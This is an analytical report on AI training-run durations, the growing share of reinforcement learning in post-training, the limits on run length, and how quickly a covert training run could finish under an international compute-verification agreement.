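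Tasks that use tools make the load even less regular, because the model often has to wait. For K2-Horizon's web-search specialist, about 84% of the text in an attempt came from the search tools. SpaceXAI says attempts can run for many hours while training continues on tens of thousands of chips. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than training does. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning.

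An inspector who saw only the chips generating text could mistake a reinforcement learning run for a company serving its customers. The difference would show in how often the weights change. A commercial service can use the same weights for weeks, whereas INTELLECT-3's servers loaded a new set every 25 minutes. Each set is about 212 gigabytes (106 billion parameters at two bytes each). Reinforcement learning also needs tasks and environments to run them in. INTELLECT-3's coding tasks alone ran in more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once. An inspector with access to network traffic or operating records could look for these signs, but measurements of power use might not reveal them.

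The same overlap complicates any FLOP limit on post-training. A limit that counts only the weight updates leaves out most of the computation in a reinforcement learning run, but one that also counts the model's attempts requires a verifier to tell them apart from ordinary use.

### The growing share of post-training

At the end of 2024, post-training could still be a tiny part of training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, which the company's 2,048 chips could have completed in about two and a half hours. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

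The ratio began to change around September 2024 with new methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining computation about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration for GPT-4.5, they would reduce pretraining from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training would stay at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies from one test to another.

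OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until it had used as much computation as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to do either. A larger model takes longer to run through its tasks, and scaling up post-training requires many experiments and a lot of new data. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something, so it scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released GPT-5 in August 2025. This is an outside reconstruction, but it fits SemiAnalysis's account. *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone improved its models for 18 months.

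Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months, but could not keep that up for much more than a year before post-training took up most of the budget. At that pace, a hundredfold gap would close in eight months. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that xAI used equal computation for pretraining and reinforcement learning in Grok 4, which it launched in July 2025, ten months after the new methods appeared. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor later disclosed using more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. Both reports are second-hand, and neither gives a figure in FLOP.

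Post-training still takes a small share of chip-hours for many open models. It took less than 2% of EngGPT2's chip-hours, and the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took about 12% as many chip-hours as the main phase of pretraining.

Where post-training accounts for half of training compute, it could take longer than pretraining. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, utilisation is 12.5% for reinforcement learning and 25% for pretraining. At those rates, a developer who pretrained a model for 90 days would need another 180 days to do the same amount of computation in reinforcement learning on the same chips. None of the post-training runs in the table lasted nearly that long, so either few developers do that much post-training or those that do use more chips.

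### What could give a verifier more time

Preparatory experiments could give early warning of a covert run. Chen and colleagues needed three months from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to the finished models, and the final run took only three weeks of that. But a verifier could easily miss the early work or have no grounds to object to it. The 1-billion-parameter model in *Train Once, Answer All* took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP on eight chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would not require approval for a run that small or monitoring of so few chips. But it would require approval to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the nearly 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's data, which takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

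A developer could also finish the experiments before an agreement took effect, or rely on published ones. The K2-Horizon team, for example, has released its training data, code, logs and 380 checkpoints.

Post-training adds time more dependably, because a model fresh from pretraining is seldom ready for demanding work. The documented cases suggest that post-training takes one to seven weeks, or a little more if the developer has to run many trials. But most of these runs used about 500 chips or fewer, so if inspectors shut down the main cluster and the developer still has a copy of the weights, it can finish post-training on a much smaller cluster.

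Some models also need less post-training than others. The K2-Horizon team put instructions and examples of tool use into mid-training. Before any post-training, its largest model scored 92.5% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, while four finished models of the same class scored between 85.8% and 91.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised the average reward from 69% to 80% on office tasks and from 55% to 62% on web search. The model specialized for search stopped improving after 20 updates. So a developer who had to stop reinforcement learning halfway might lose very little.

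### What could leave a verifier less time

Pretraining can produce a usable model without reaching its planned end. Many developers lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, because small final updates let the weights settle. A run stopped halfway misses those small updates, but a short extra stage can supply them. *Train Once, Answer All* followed the schedule of a longer run for 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. The K2-Horizon team didn't lower the rate during pretraining for its largest model. It averaged four late checkpoints, which has a similar effect, and lowered the rate in mid-training.

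An interruption delays a training run only slightly if the weights survive. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps in a run of 450,000, so a sudden stop would have lost less than a thousandth of the work. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the training data and restarted from the weights, discarding the rest of the saved training state. They brought the learning rate back to its former level in only 1,000 steps.

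The last part of a run can matter more than its share of the computation suggests. When the largest K2-Horizon model finished the first stage of mid-training, it had processed about 95% of the text it would see before post-training. Over the remaining 5%, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 70.7% to 84.9%, and its AIME score rose from 81.3% to 92.5%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by less than half a point. Stopping a run at 95% may therefore deny the developer a good deal of reasoning ability, at least for a while. Finishing the last 5% of a 90-day run would take four or five days on the original cluster, or about six weeks on one a tenth of the size.

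Starting from an existing model saves far more time than stopping early. The three-week Thomson run raised Qwen3.5-397B's average score across a wide range of tests from 73.0% to 78.5%, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues say this makes up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading companies. That probably overstates the gain in general ability, because many of the tests cover law and tax, the fields Thomson Reuters cared about most, and the model's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. The run also depended on much earlier work. Its chips cost less than $450,000, while the whole development effort cost about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the company can reuse.

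Other teams have needed even less computing. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 H200-hours, including further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for a model that started from existing weights. On 512 H200s, that would take a little over four days, though the total excludes tests and discarded runs.

### New models and improved old ones

For a new frontier model, the end of pretraining is still a reasonable deadline for detecting a secret run. If the run is stopped a few days before then, the developer still has a somewhat weaker model. Stopping the developer a few weeks after pretraining may still prevent the finished model, but a verifier can count on those weeks only if it can secure the weights or if post-training also needs a very large cluster. At some companies it now seems to, since SpaceXAI describes using tens of thousands of chips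 for reinforcement learning on Grok 4.5. The deadline is later for models whose abilities depend more on post-training at that scale.

A verifier has much less time to catch a developer improving an old model, because the developer can skip most or all of pretraining. The runs described here took about three weeks on a few hundred chips. If the response takes 30 days, as in the earlier example, such a run finishes before anyone can stop it, even if the verifier notices it on the first day. How much the developer gains depends on the model it starts from and how much reinforcement learning it does. Reinforcement learning can take more computation than pretraining did, as with Composer 1.5, so the largest improvements may need longer runs or more chips.

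A cap designed for pretraining could miss these runs. Based on Epoch AI's utilisation figures for reinforcement learning, MiniMax-M1's three weeks on 512 chips used between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is at most a fifth of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training outright. Their lower limit for post-training is meant for runs of this kind, but to enforce it, a verifier would have to detect such a run on a few hundred chips that spend most of their time generating text.

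## Are training runs getting longer, and what limits their length?

Frontier training runs got about 40% longer each year from 2020 to early 2025. The few runs from 2026 with known dates suggest that this growth has stopped, at least for pretraining, and that some developers now use bigger clusters to finish sooner. A run of much more than six to nine months is seldom worth planning, because a rival could start later with better chips and methods and still overtake it. Finishing a frontier run in only a few days would take more chips than almost any developer has, and beyond a certain number the chips spend too much of their time exchanging data.

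### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the length of training runs for frontier language models was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, or doubling about every two years. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the five largest by training computation at its release, and its database had durations for 38 such models. It fitted a constant yearly growth rate to those durations by release date. To check how much the result depended on particular models, it repeated the fit on random samples drawn from the 38, and 90% of the estimates fell between 1.3 and 1.5.

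Longer runs were a large part of how developers scaled up training. Epoch AI found that, since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, training time accounts for about a third of the resulting growth in compute, the number of chips for about 40% and chip speed for the rest. The training time figure is higher than 1.4, probably because this analysis starts earlier and covers a different set of models.

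Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year.

### Have runs kept getting longer?

Epoch AI projected that the longest frontier training runs would reach 8.6 months in May 2027. If run length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, that projection implies about four months in February 2025 and six and a half months in July 2026. Grok 3, from February 2025, took about three months. xAI's 2-trillion-parameter model was due to finish in July 2026 after five to nine weeks of training, less than a third of the length the trend implies.

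Training runs may have stopped getting longer well before 2026. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 95 days to train, and Grok 3, released nearly two years later, took about 90. Growth of 1.4 times a year would have almost doubled the duration in that time. Much of the rise seems to have come earlier, between GPT-3's 15 days and GPT-4's 95. A straight line fitted to all the models gives one average growth rate even if durations rose steeply and then levelled off, so the narrow interval around 1.4 is not evidence that the growth was steady. GPT-4.5 may have been an exception, since its run could have lasted more than five months.

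Faster chips have shortened some runs. Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, pretrained its 400-billion-parameter model Trinity Large in 33 days, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are about twice as fast as chips of the H100's generation. Lucas Atkins, the company's chief technology officer, said that the older chips would probably have taken two to three months, and that by then "we're in a completely new generation of models". The budget also limited the run's length. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* explains that the company could pay for just over 30 days on the machines, and that the team designed the model to fit that limit.

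Trinity Large is much smaller than the leading companies' models, but those companies have also gained computing power quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could repeat Grok 3's pretraining in about a week. No company would normally commit a whole site to one run, but a tenth of it could finish in under ten weeks.

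Pretraining runs have probably stopped getting longer, but the evidence is a handful of runs, not all of them reliably dated. Grok 5 is the main reason for doubt, because its long development may include one very long run. 新智元 reports that on 10 November Musk suggested Grok 5 might need another two or three months to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why a later start can win

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a developer should train to get the most computation for its money by a fixed deadline. The best length balances the extra training time gained by starting early against the better chips that the same money buys later.

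Suppose that the deadline is T years from now and the developer starts after S years. (In the timing condition for detection, T was the length of the run itself.) Three steps lead to the result:

1. The run lasts for the time that remains, T − S.
2. Chips improve steadily. If g is their yearly growth rate, a dollar spent after S years buys e^(gS) times as much computing speed as a dollar spent today.
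3. Total computation is speed multiplied by time, so it is proportional to **(T − S) × e^(gS)**.

Waiting a little longer raises the speed by a fraction g for each year of delay, and uses up a fraction 1/(T − S) of the remaining time. While plenty of time remains, the gain in speed is larger, and the developer should wait. Close to the deadline, the loss of time is larger, and it should already have started. The best moment is when the two are equal:

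**g = 1/(T − S), so the best run length is T − S = 1/g**

Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of the total with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g.

The paper's estimate for chips was g = 0.281, so a dollar buys about 32% more chip speed after a year's wait. A developer with ten years left would lose a tenth of its time by waiting a year, which is worthwhile for that gain. If it had only one year left, waiting another month would lose it 8% of its time and gain it only 2% more speed.

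The deadline affects when a run should start, but not its best length. This matters because developers seldom work to one fixed date. Sevilla and colleagues imagine many laboratories starting runs at different times. In any given quarter, the released model trained with the most computation will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. A laboratory that trained for much longer would be overtaken by rivals that started later.

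### How long the longest useful run is

With g = 0.281, the best length is 1/0.281, or about 3.6 years. That counts only improvements in chips. Training methods also improve, and a developer who starts a long run is largely stuck with the methods chosen at the start. The paper therefore adds the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to that of chips. The best measurement at the time was a 44-fold gain over seven years, or a rate of 0.541 a year, which shortens the best length to 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or about 1.2 years. But this measurement came from computer vision, and the paper suggests that some kinds of progress may have been faster.

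Epoch AI repeated the calculation in 2025 with newer estimates. Chips were improving 1.35 times a year for the same money, and algorithms 3 times. The formula needs the natural logarithms of these multipliers:

- chips: ln 1.35 = 0.30
- algorithms: ln 3 = 1.10
- best length: 1/(0.30 + 1.10) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty is about algorithmic progress, which could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's projection that run lengths would reach the limit around May 2027 is even less certain, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. By November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of chip improvement to 1.49 times a year, which shortens the best length only to about eight months.

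Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that training runs would reach a one-year limit around 2029, or a three-year limit in 2031. Both projections assume that runs keep getting longer until they reach the limit, which is now doubtful.

### Whether rising budgets shorten the limit

Developers also have reason to wait if they expect to have more money later. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.25 per year. Adding this to the other two rates gives a limit of 1/(0.30 + 1.10 + 1.25) = 0.38 years, or about 4.5 months.

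Epoch AI left budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way. Developers who start early can then still use later budget increases, by buying more chips and connecting them to the same run. Sevilla and colleagues showed in 2022 that if chips and budgets are the only things that improve, adding chips during the run exactly cancels the effect of growing budgets, and the best length goes back to 3.6 years.

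The cancellation is no longer exact once algorithms also improve. In a fast-growing company, chips that arrive late do most of a long run's computing, so starting later loses only the early chips' smaller contribution and lets the rest use newer algorithms. For this case, a calculation added to the paper in May 2026 gives a limit of 10.2 months with the 2022 growth rates and about 6.4 months with the newer rates.

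| What improves with waiting | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budget; no chips added during the run | 9.1 months | 7.7 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget; chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.4 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget; no chips added during the run | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |

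The newer rates are yearly gains of 1.35 times for chips, 3 times for algorithms and 3.5 times for budgets. Epoch AI published the 8.6-month figure, and the others in that column come from applying the paper's equations to the same rates. The paper's conclusion still gives an even lower figure of 2.5 months, which comes from a mistake that the team corrected elsewhere in the text in 2023.

The 6.4-month case is arguably the most realistic, since budgets grow and developers add chips. The Olmo 3 team, for example, doubled its cluster nine and a half days into the main phase of pretraining. But the calculation also assumes that methods stay fixed from the first day, which is too strict. The K2-Horizon team changed its training data partway through, and a developer that can improve its methods during a run has less reason to cut it short. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate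 of the limit, and 4.5 months is probably too low.

### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

Critics of the model object that actual runs have been much shorter than it predicts. Pretraining a frontier model has typically taken about three months, and the longest large language model runs on Epoch AI's list took about six. Developers also don't seem to make the trade-off the formula describes. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. Many developers don't use the newest chips anyway. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 on the H100, which dates from 2022.

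The formula also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, although a company can go on using them for other work. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any length of time, its best choice under the formula would be to wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on an enormous cluster. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not apply to developers who rent a small part of a large provider's capacity, and they expect such developers to prefer shorter runs on more chips.

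These objections show that the model describes developers' decisions poorly, but they matter less when it is used as an upper limit. A developer in a hurry will train for less time than the formula recommends, and few have any reason to train for longer. Uncertainty also shortens runs, because a company that can't predict the next improvement will avoid committing its chips for a year. Even developers who don't know the formula are affected, because a model that takes too long to train will look outdated on release. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives this as the reason that runs rarely exceed six months.

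The formula also helps explain why runs are so much shorter than the limit. Near the best length, changing a run's length has little effect on the total. A run half as long as the best one, finishing by the same deadline, still gets 82% as much computation after allowing for better algorithms. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run gets about 66%. A developer might easily accept that loss to keep its chips free for experiments and customers in the meantime, or because it can't predict market demand nine months ahead.

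At least one training run has lasted longer than the shortest estimates allow. The longest run that Epoch AI lists for a language model between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP took 180 days, well over 4.5 months, and GPT-4.5's run may also have exceeded 4.5 months. All of these limits also depend on continued progress in chips and algorithms. If that progress slowed, g would fall and longer runs would become worthwhile.

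### The supply of chips

A developer with enough chips could in principle train a frontier model in days, but the usual obstacle is getting them. Finishing in half the time takes at least twice as many chips, which the developer has to divert from other work or buy.

Josh You estimated that one very large run would have tied up half of OpenAI's chips for three months. According to Transformer, the estimate is based on a total of about 500,000 GPUs, of which a run of 10^27 FLOP needed at least 200,000. A one-month run would have needed three times as many chips, more than OpenAI had. By one estimate, serving customers already took up 44% of the company's computing power. Even the largest sites have to divide their capacity. Anthropic's agreements for computing power at Colossus 2, for example, cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 新智元.

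Developers now have to wait longer to get more computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. They once only had to rent a small number of chips. By the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands, with long negotiations and delivery times, and further growth requires new data centres and chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

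The worldwide supply of AI chips sets a broader limit. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing capacity of chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Frontier training computation has grown faster, at about fivefold a year. If that continues, developers will have to use a growing share of the world's chips, make better use of them or train for longer. Shorter runs would require even more chips. If runs stay at one or two months, it will probably be because the largest models are growing more slowly or more of the computation has moved to post-training.

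### Communication between chips

A developer with unlimited chips would still face a limit, because the chips have to exchange data as they work. As Epoch AI explains, developers can divide a training run in four ways:

- **By text.** Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. The groups combine their results before every update to the weights.
- **By layer.** Different chips hold different layers of the network, and each passes its output to the next.
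- **Within a layer.** Several chips share the calculations of one layer and combine their results after every one or two steps.
- **By expert.** Many models contain specialised parts called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Different chips can hold different experts.

Large runs combine several of these methods. Falcon-180B's developers used 64 copies of the model, cut each into eight groups of layers and split every layer eight ways, which took 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

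Dividing the work among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece, which it processes less efficiently. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If a chip's matrices are half as wide, it has an eighth as much arithmetic to do but must still move a quarter as much data, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data from memory. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that an H100 running 8-bit arithmetic needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to stay fully busy. Connections between chips are slower than each chip's own memory, so they often become the bottleneck first.

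### The limit on useful batch size

Larger batches would give every chip more work, since thousands of chips can share the text for a single update. But a batch is only used to estimate how the weights should change, and once that estimate is accurate enough, more text hardly improves it.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a standard approximation:

**progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + b₀/b)**

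Here b is the batch size, and b₀ is the critical batch size, beyond which the benefit of a larger batch drops off quickly. When b equals b₀, an update makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so twice the computation brings only a third more progress.

The developer therefore has to make many updates, one after another. A model that learns from 20 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million needs 5 million updates. The cluster has about 1.6 seconds for each update if the run is to finish in 90 days, but only 0.16 seconds if it is to finish in nine, and all the exchanges of data have to fit into that time.

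Bigger runs can use bigger batches, but probably not much bigger ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the run's FLOP, so a run ten times as large can use batches only about 1.5 times as large. Better methods might allow larger batches. Arcee AI used the Muon optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) for Trinity Large, partly because it allows larger useful batches.

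### The largest run that fits into a given time

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run over a given number of chips. They counted a run as efficient if its utilisation stayed above 80% of what a single chip can sustain. With H100s and 2024 networks, the largest run a developer could complete efficiently in three months was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 50 times the estimated training compute of Grok 3. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit was 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

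The limit falls steeply for shorter runs. A model with twice as many parameters can occupy about twice as many chips efficiently. It also needs about twice as much text, so its total computation is four times as large and training takes twice as long. The largest efficient run therefore grows with the square of the time available:

| Time available | Largest efficient run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed at 40% utilisation |
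|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 × 10^28 | 13 million |
| 3 months | 2 × 10^28 | 6 million |
| 1 month | 2 × 10^27 | 2 million |
| 1 week | 1 × 10^26 | 500,000 |

Only the three-month limit comes from the simulation. The others come from applying the square rule to it. The run in each row would need hundreds of thousands or millions of chips, and only the last would fit into Colossus 2, the largest known site. Nearly every developer has far too few chips to reach these communication limits, so its chip supply determines how short a run can be.

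Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that small changes in their assumptions could move the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude. If the true limit were ten times lower, the shortest efficient run of 10^26 FLOP would take about three weeks instead of one. They also ignore chip failures, which makes the estimate optimistic for very large clusters. But faster connections between groups of chips, already available in 2024, could raise the limit to about 10^30 FLOP. Research published just before the paper suggested that useful batch sizes grow faster than it assumes, and Epoch AI calculates that this would raise the limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

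A developer willing to waste chips can also go beyond the efficient limit. When slow connections are the bottleneck, doubling the number of chips still makes the run about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, all of Colossus 2 could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about three days. More chips stop helping only when the delay in sending any signal, a few millionths of a second for each step, takes up all the time. Because of this delay, no run above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP can finish within three months, however many chips the developer has. The same delay sets a minimum of about five hours for a 10^26 FLOP run, but no existing cluster is large enough to come close to that.

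## How long would a covert run take, and can an agreement lengthen it?

A covert run could be much shorter than the three months that commercial pretraining has typically taken. A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 FLOP in about a month, while one with 1,000 would need almost eight years. An agreement can lengthen covert runs mainly by limiting how many chips anyone can hide and by slowing the research that makes training more efficient.

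### Why commercial durations are a poor guide

A covert developer could put every chip it has into one run, whereas a company also needs chips for experiments and customers. If the agreement also forbids models well behind the frontier, the covert developer may settle for one of those. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times the 10^24 FLOP threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. DeepSeek needed 54 days on 2,048 chips, but 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the same computation in about nine days.

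A covert run could also be longer than a commercial one. A developer with few chips and no competitors can wait longer for a run to finish, and it may prefer a small cluster because fewer people will notice it.

The table applies the duration formula from the first section, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and the last row scales from that figure.

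| Size of run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| Power draw, if the chips are H100s | 1.3 MW | 13 MW | 130 MW |

As in the first section's example, breakdowns would add to these computing times, and a different utilisation or number format could halve or double them. The seven-hour figure is too low because, with the communication limits described in the previous section, an efficient run of 10^24 FLOP takes at least about 15 hours.

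The relevant row depends on what the developer wants and what the agreement forbids. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the compute in the third row is enough to train a model near the current frontier. Of the proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list, one starts at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A violator with 10,000 chips would cross the lowest of these limits in three days and the highest in eight years.

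### How many chips could a developer hide?

Nobody knows how many chips a determined state could keep out of an agreement, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster would have at most roughly a million. They start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

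Past smuggling suggests the bound is not absurdly high. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Those controls were much weaker than inspections under a training agreement would be, and no single project is likely to hold all the smuggled chips. But a project with a tenth of the median estimate could complete 10^26 FLOP in 44 days.

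The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about a joint American and Chinese search. It estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If that share applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the search would miss about 300,000. If those chips were in one cluster and each were as fast as an H100, they could complete 10^26 FLOP in ten days. Even this search might therefore leave enough hardware for a short run, and the search's value would depend on how widely the remaining chips were scattered.

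A developer could also misuse chips it has declared. It would have no building to hide, and the cluster could be far larger than any hidden one. But the run would be easier to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to every chip from a single point. If inspectors are already on site and have the authority to order a shutdown, the response could take hours instead of weeks.

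### Footprint and exposure

Adding chips shortens a run but makes the site easier to find, because a larger cluster needs more electricity, cooling equipment and staff. A smaller cluster is harder to find, but the run takes longer, which gives the verifier more time to detect it.

Both Scher and colleagues and Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that smaller ones are much harder to find. The evidence for that boundary is thin, and comes largely from one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts, but the sample included only four smaller sites, all of which it missed. Intelligence agencies may find sites that the program would miss. But a state that worked hard at concealment might hide larger sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule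 out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

There are also more sites to check if smaller data centres are included. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

This trade-off constrains a violator much more for a large run than for a small one. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a month on 100,000 chips, but a cluster that size is hard to hide. On 1,000 chips it would take eight years, longer than AI chips usually stay in service. On 10,000 chips it would take 289 days, at a site that satellites could probably identify. For a run of 10^24 FLOP there is hardly any trade-off, because 1,000 chips are difficult to find and could finish in only 29 days.

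Sites seem to become much easier to detect at around 10,000 chips, so a verifier should expect a careful violator to stay below that size and accept a longer run. If the daily chance of discovery rose only in proportion to a site's size, size would make no difference to the developer's chances, because a site ten times as large would finish the run in a tenth of the time.

The hidden site also exists before the run begins, so a cluster used for a 29-day run may have been detectable for years. If the parties track all new chips, a secret cluster must use chips diverted earlier, perhaps before the agreement took effect. Scher (2025) warns in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a government expecting inspectors in a year could use that time to set up a secret data centre, which is an argument for starting inspections soon after the parties announce an agreement.

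### How long a run is worth planning under an agreement

The formula in the previous section gives the longest run worth planning as 1 divided by the combined growth rates of chips, algorithms and budgets. At today's growth rates, the limit is 4.5 months if the developer adds no chips during the run. An agreement that slowed this growth would raise the limit.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates the limit for a world with an agreement like that of Scher and colleagues. He assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year, algorithms improve by 50% and budgets grow by 3%:

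- hardware: ln 1.06 = 0.058
- algorithms: ln 1.50 = 0.405
- budgets: ln 1.03 = 0.030
- longest useful run: 1/(0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or about 740 days

The logarithms matter here. Adding the percentages directly would give about 620 days.

The three rates are assumptions that Rahman chose after corresponding with Scher and colleagues. Their agreement is meant to stop progress in algorithms and hardware altogether, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. He assumes that budgets grow at the background rate of economic growth.

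Algorithms account for more than four fifths of the total, so the result depends mostly on how far an agreement could slow research. Keeping the other two rates fixed gives:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| 3 times (recent rate) | 308 days |
| 2 times | 467 days |
| 1.5 times (Rahman's assumption) | 740 days |
| 1.2 times | 3.7 years |
| none | 11 years |

Rahman describes his assumptions as cutting the rate of hardware and software progress by more than 75%. The percentage rates do fall by that much, but the formula uses logarithmic rates, and in those terms algorithmic progress falls by only 63%. The assumed slowdown is therefore less drastic than the 75% figure suggests, though it would still be a large achievement for an agreement that has to police research.

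The other two assumptions matter less, unless they are badly wrong. If chips went on improving by 37% a year, the limit would be 487 days. If a government raised the budget of its secret project 3.5-fold each year, as AI companies have done for their largest runs, the limit would be 213 days. A project that could not obtain new chips would gain nothing from better hardware or a larger budget for it. Only the algorithms would improve, so the limit would rise to 900 days.

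A covert run could be shorter than 740 days or any of these alternatives. A violator with 100,000 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The formula also leaves out the risk of discovery, which gives a covert developer a reason to finish earlier. Rahman uses 740 days as the time available to a violator, and says that it may be generous.

A higher limit on how long a run can usefully last gives the verifier more time to detect it, but also lets a developer reach the same total compute with fewer chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 21,000 H100-equivalents over 4.5 months, but only about 3,900 over 740 days. Satellites can probably detect the larger cluster but may miss the smaller one.

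### How better algorithms shorten the run

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run to reach the same capability on the same chips takes a third as long as it would have a year earlier.

Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today and a violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the verifier needs 30 days to respond, as in the first section's example, the detection window is 259 days at first. The table shows how it would shrink at the recent rate of progress and at the slower rate that Rahman assumes:

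| Years from now | Run, algorithms 3 times better each year | Detection window | Run, algorithms 1.5 times better each year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 days | 259 days | 289 days | 259 days |
| 1 | 96 days | 66 days | 193 days | 163 days |
| 2 | 32 days | 2 days | 129 days | 99 days |
| 3 | 11 days | none | 86 days | 56 days |
| 4 | 4 days | none | 57 days | 27 days |

The window lasts about two years at the recent rate and five and a half years at the slower rate. The recent rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic improvement is twofold to sixfold a year, and the window would last a little over three years at the low end and 15 months at the high end.

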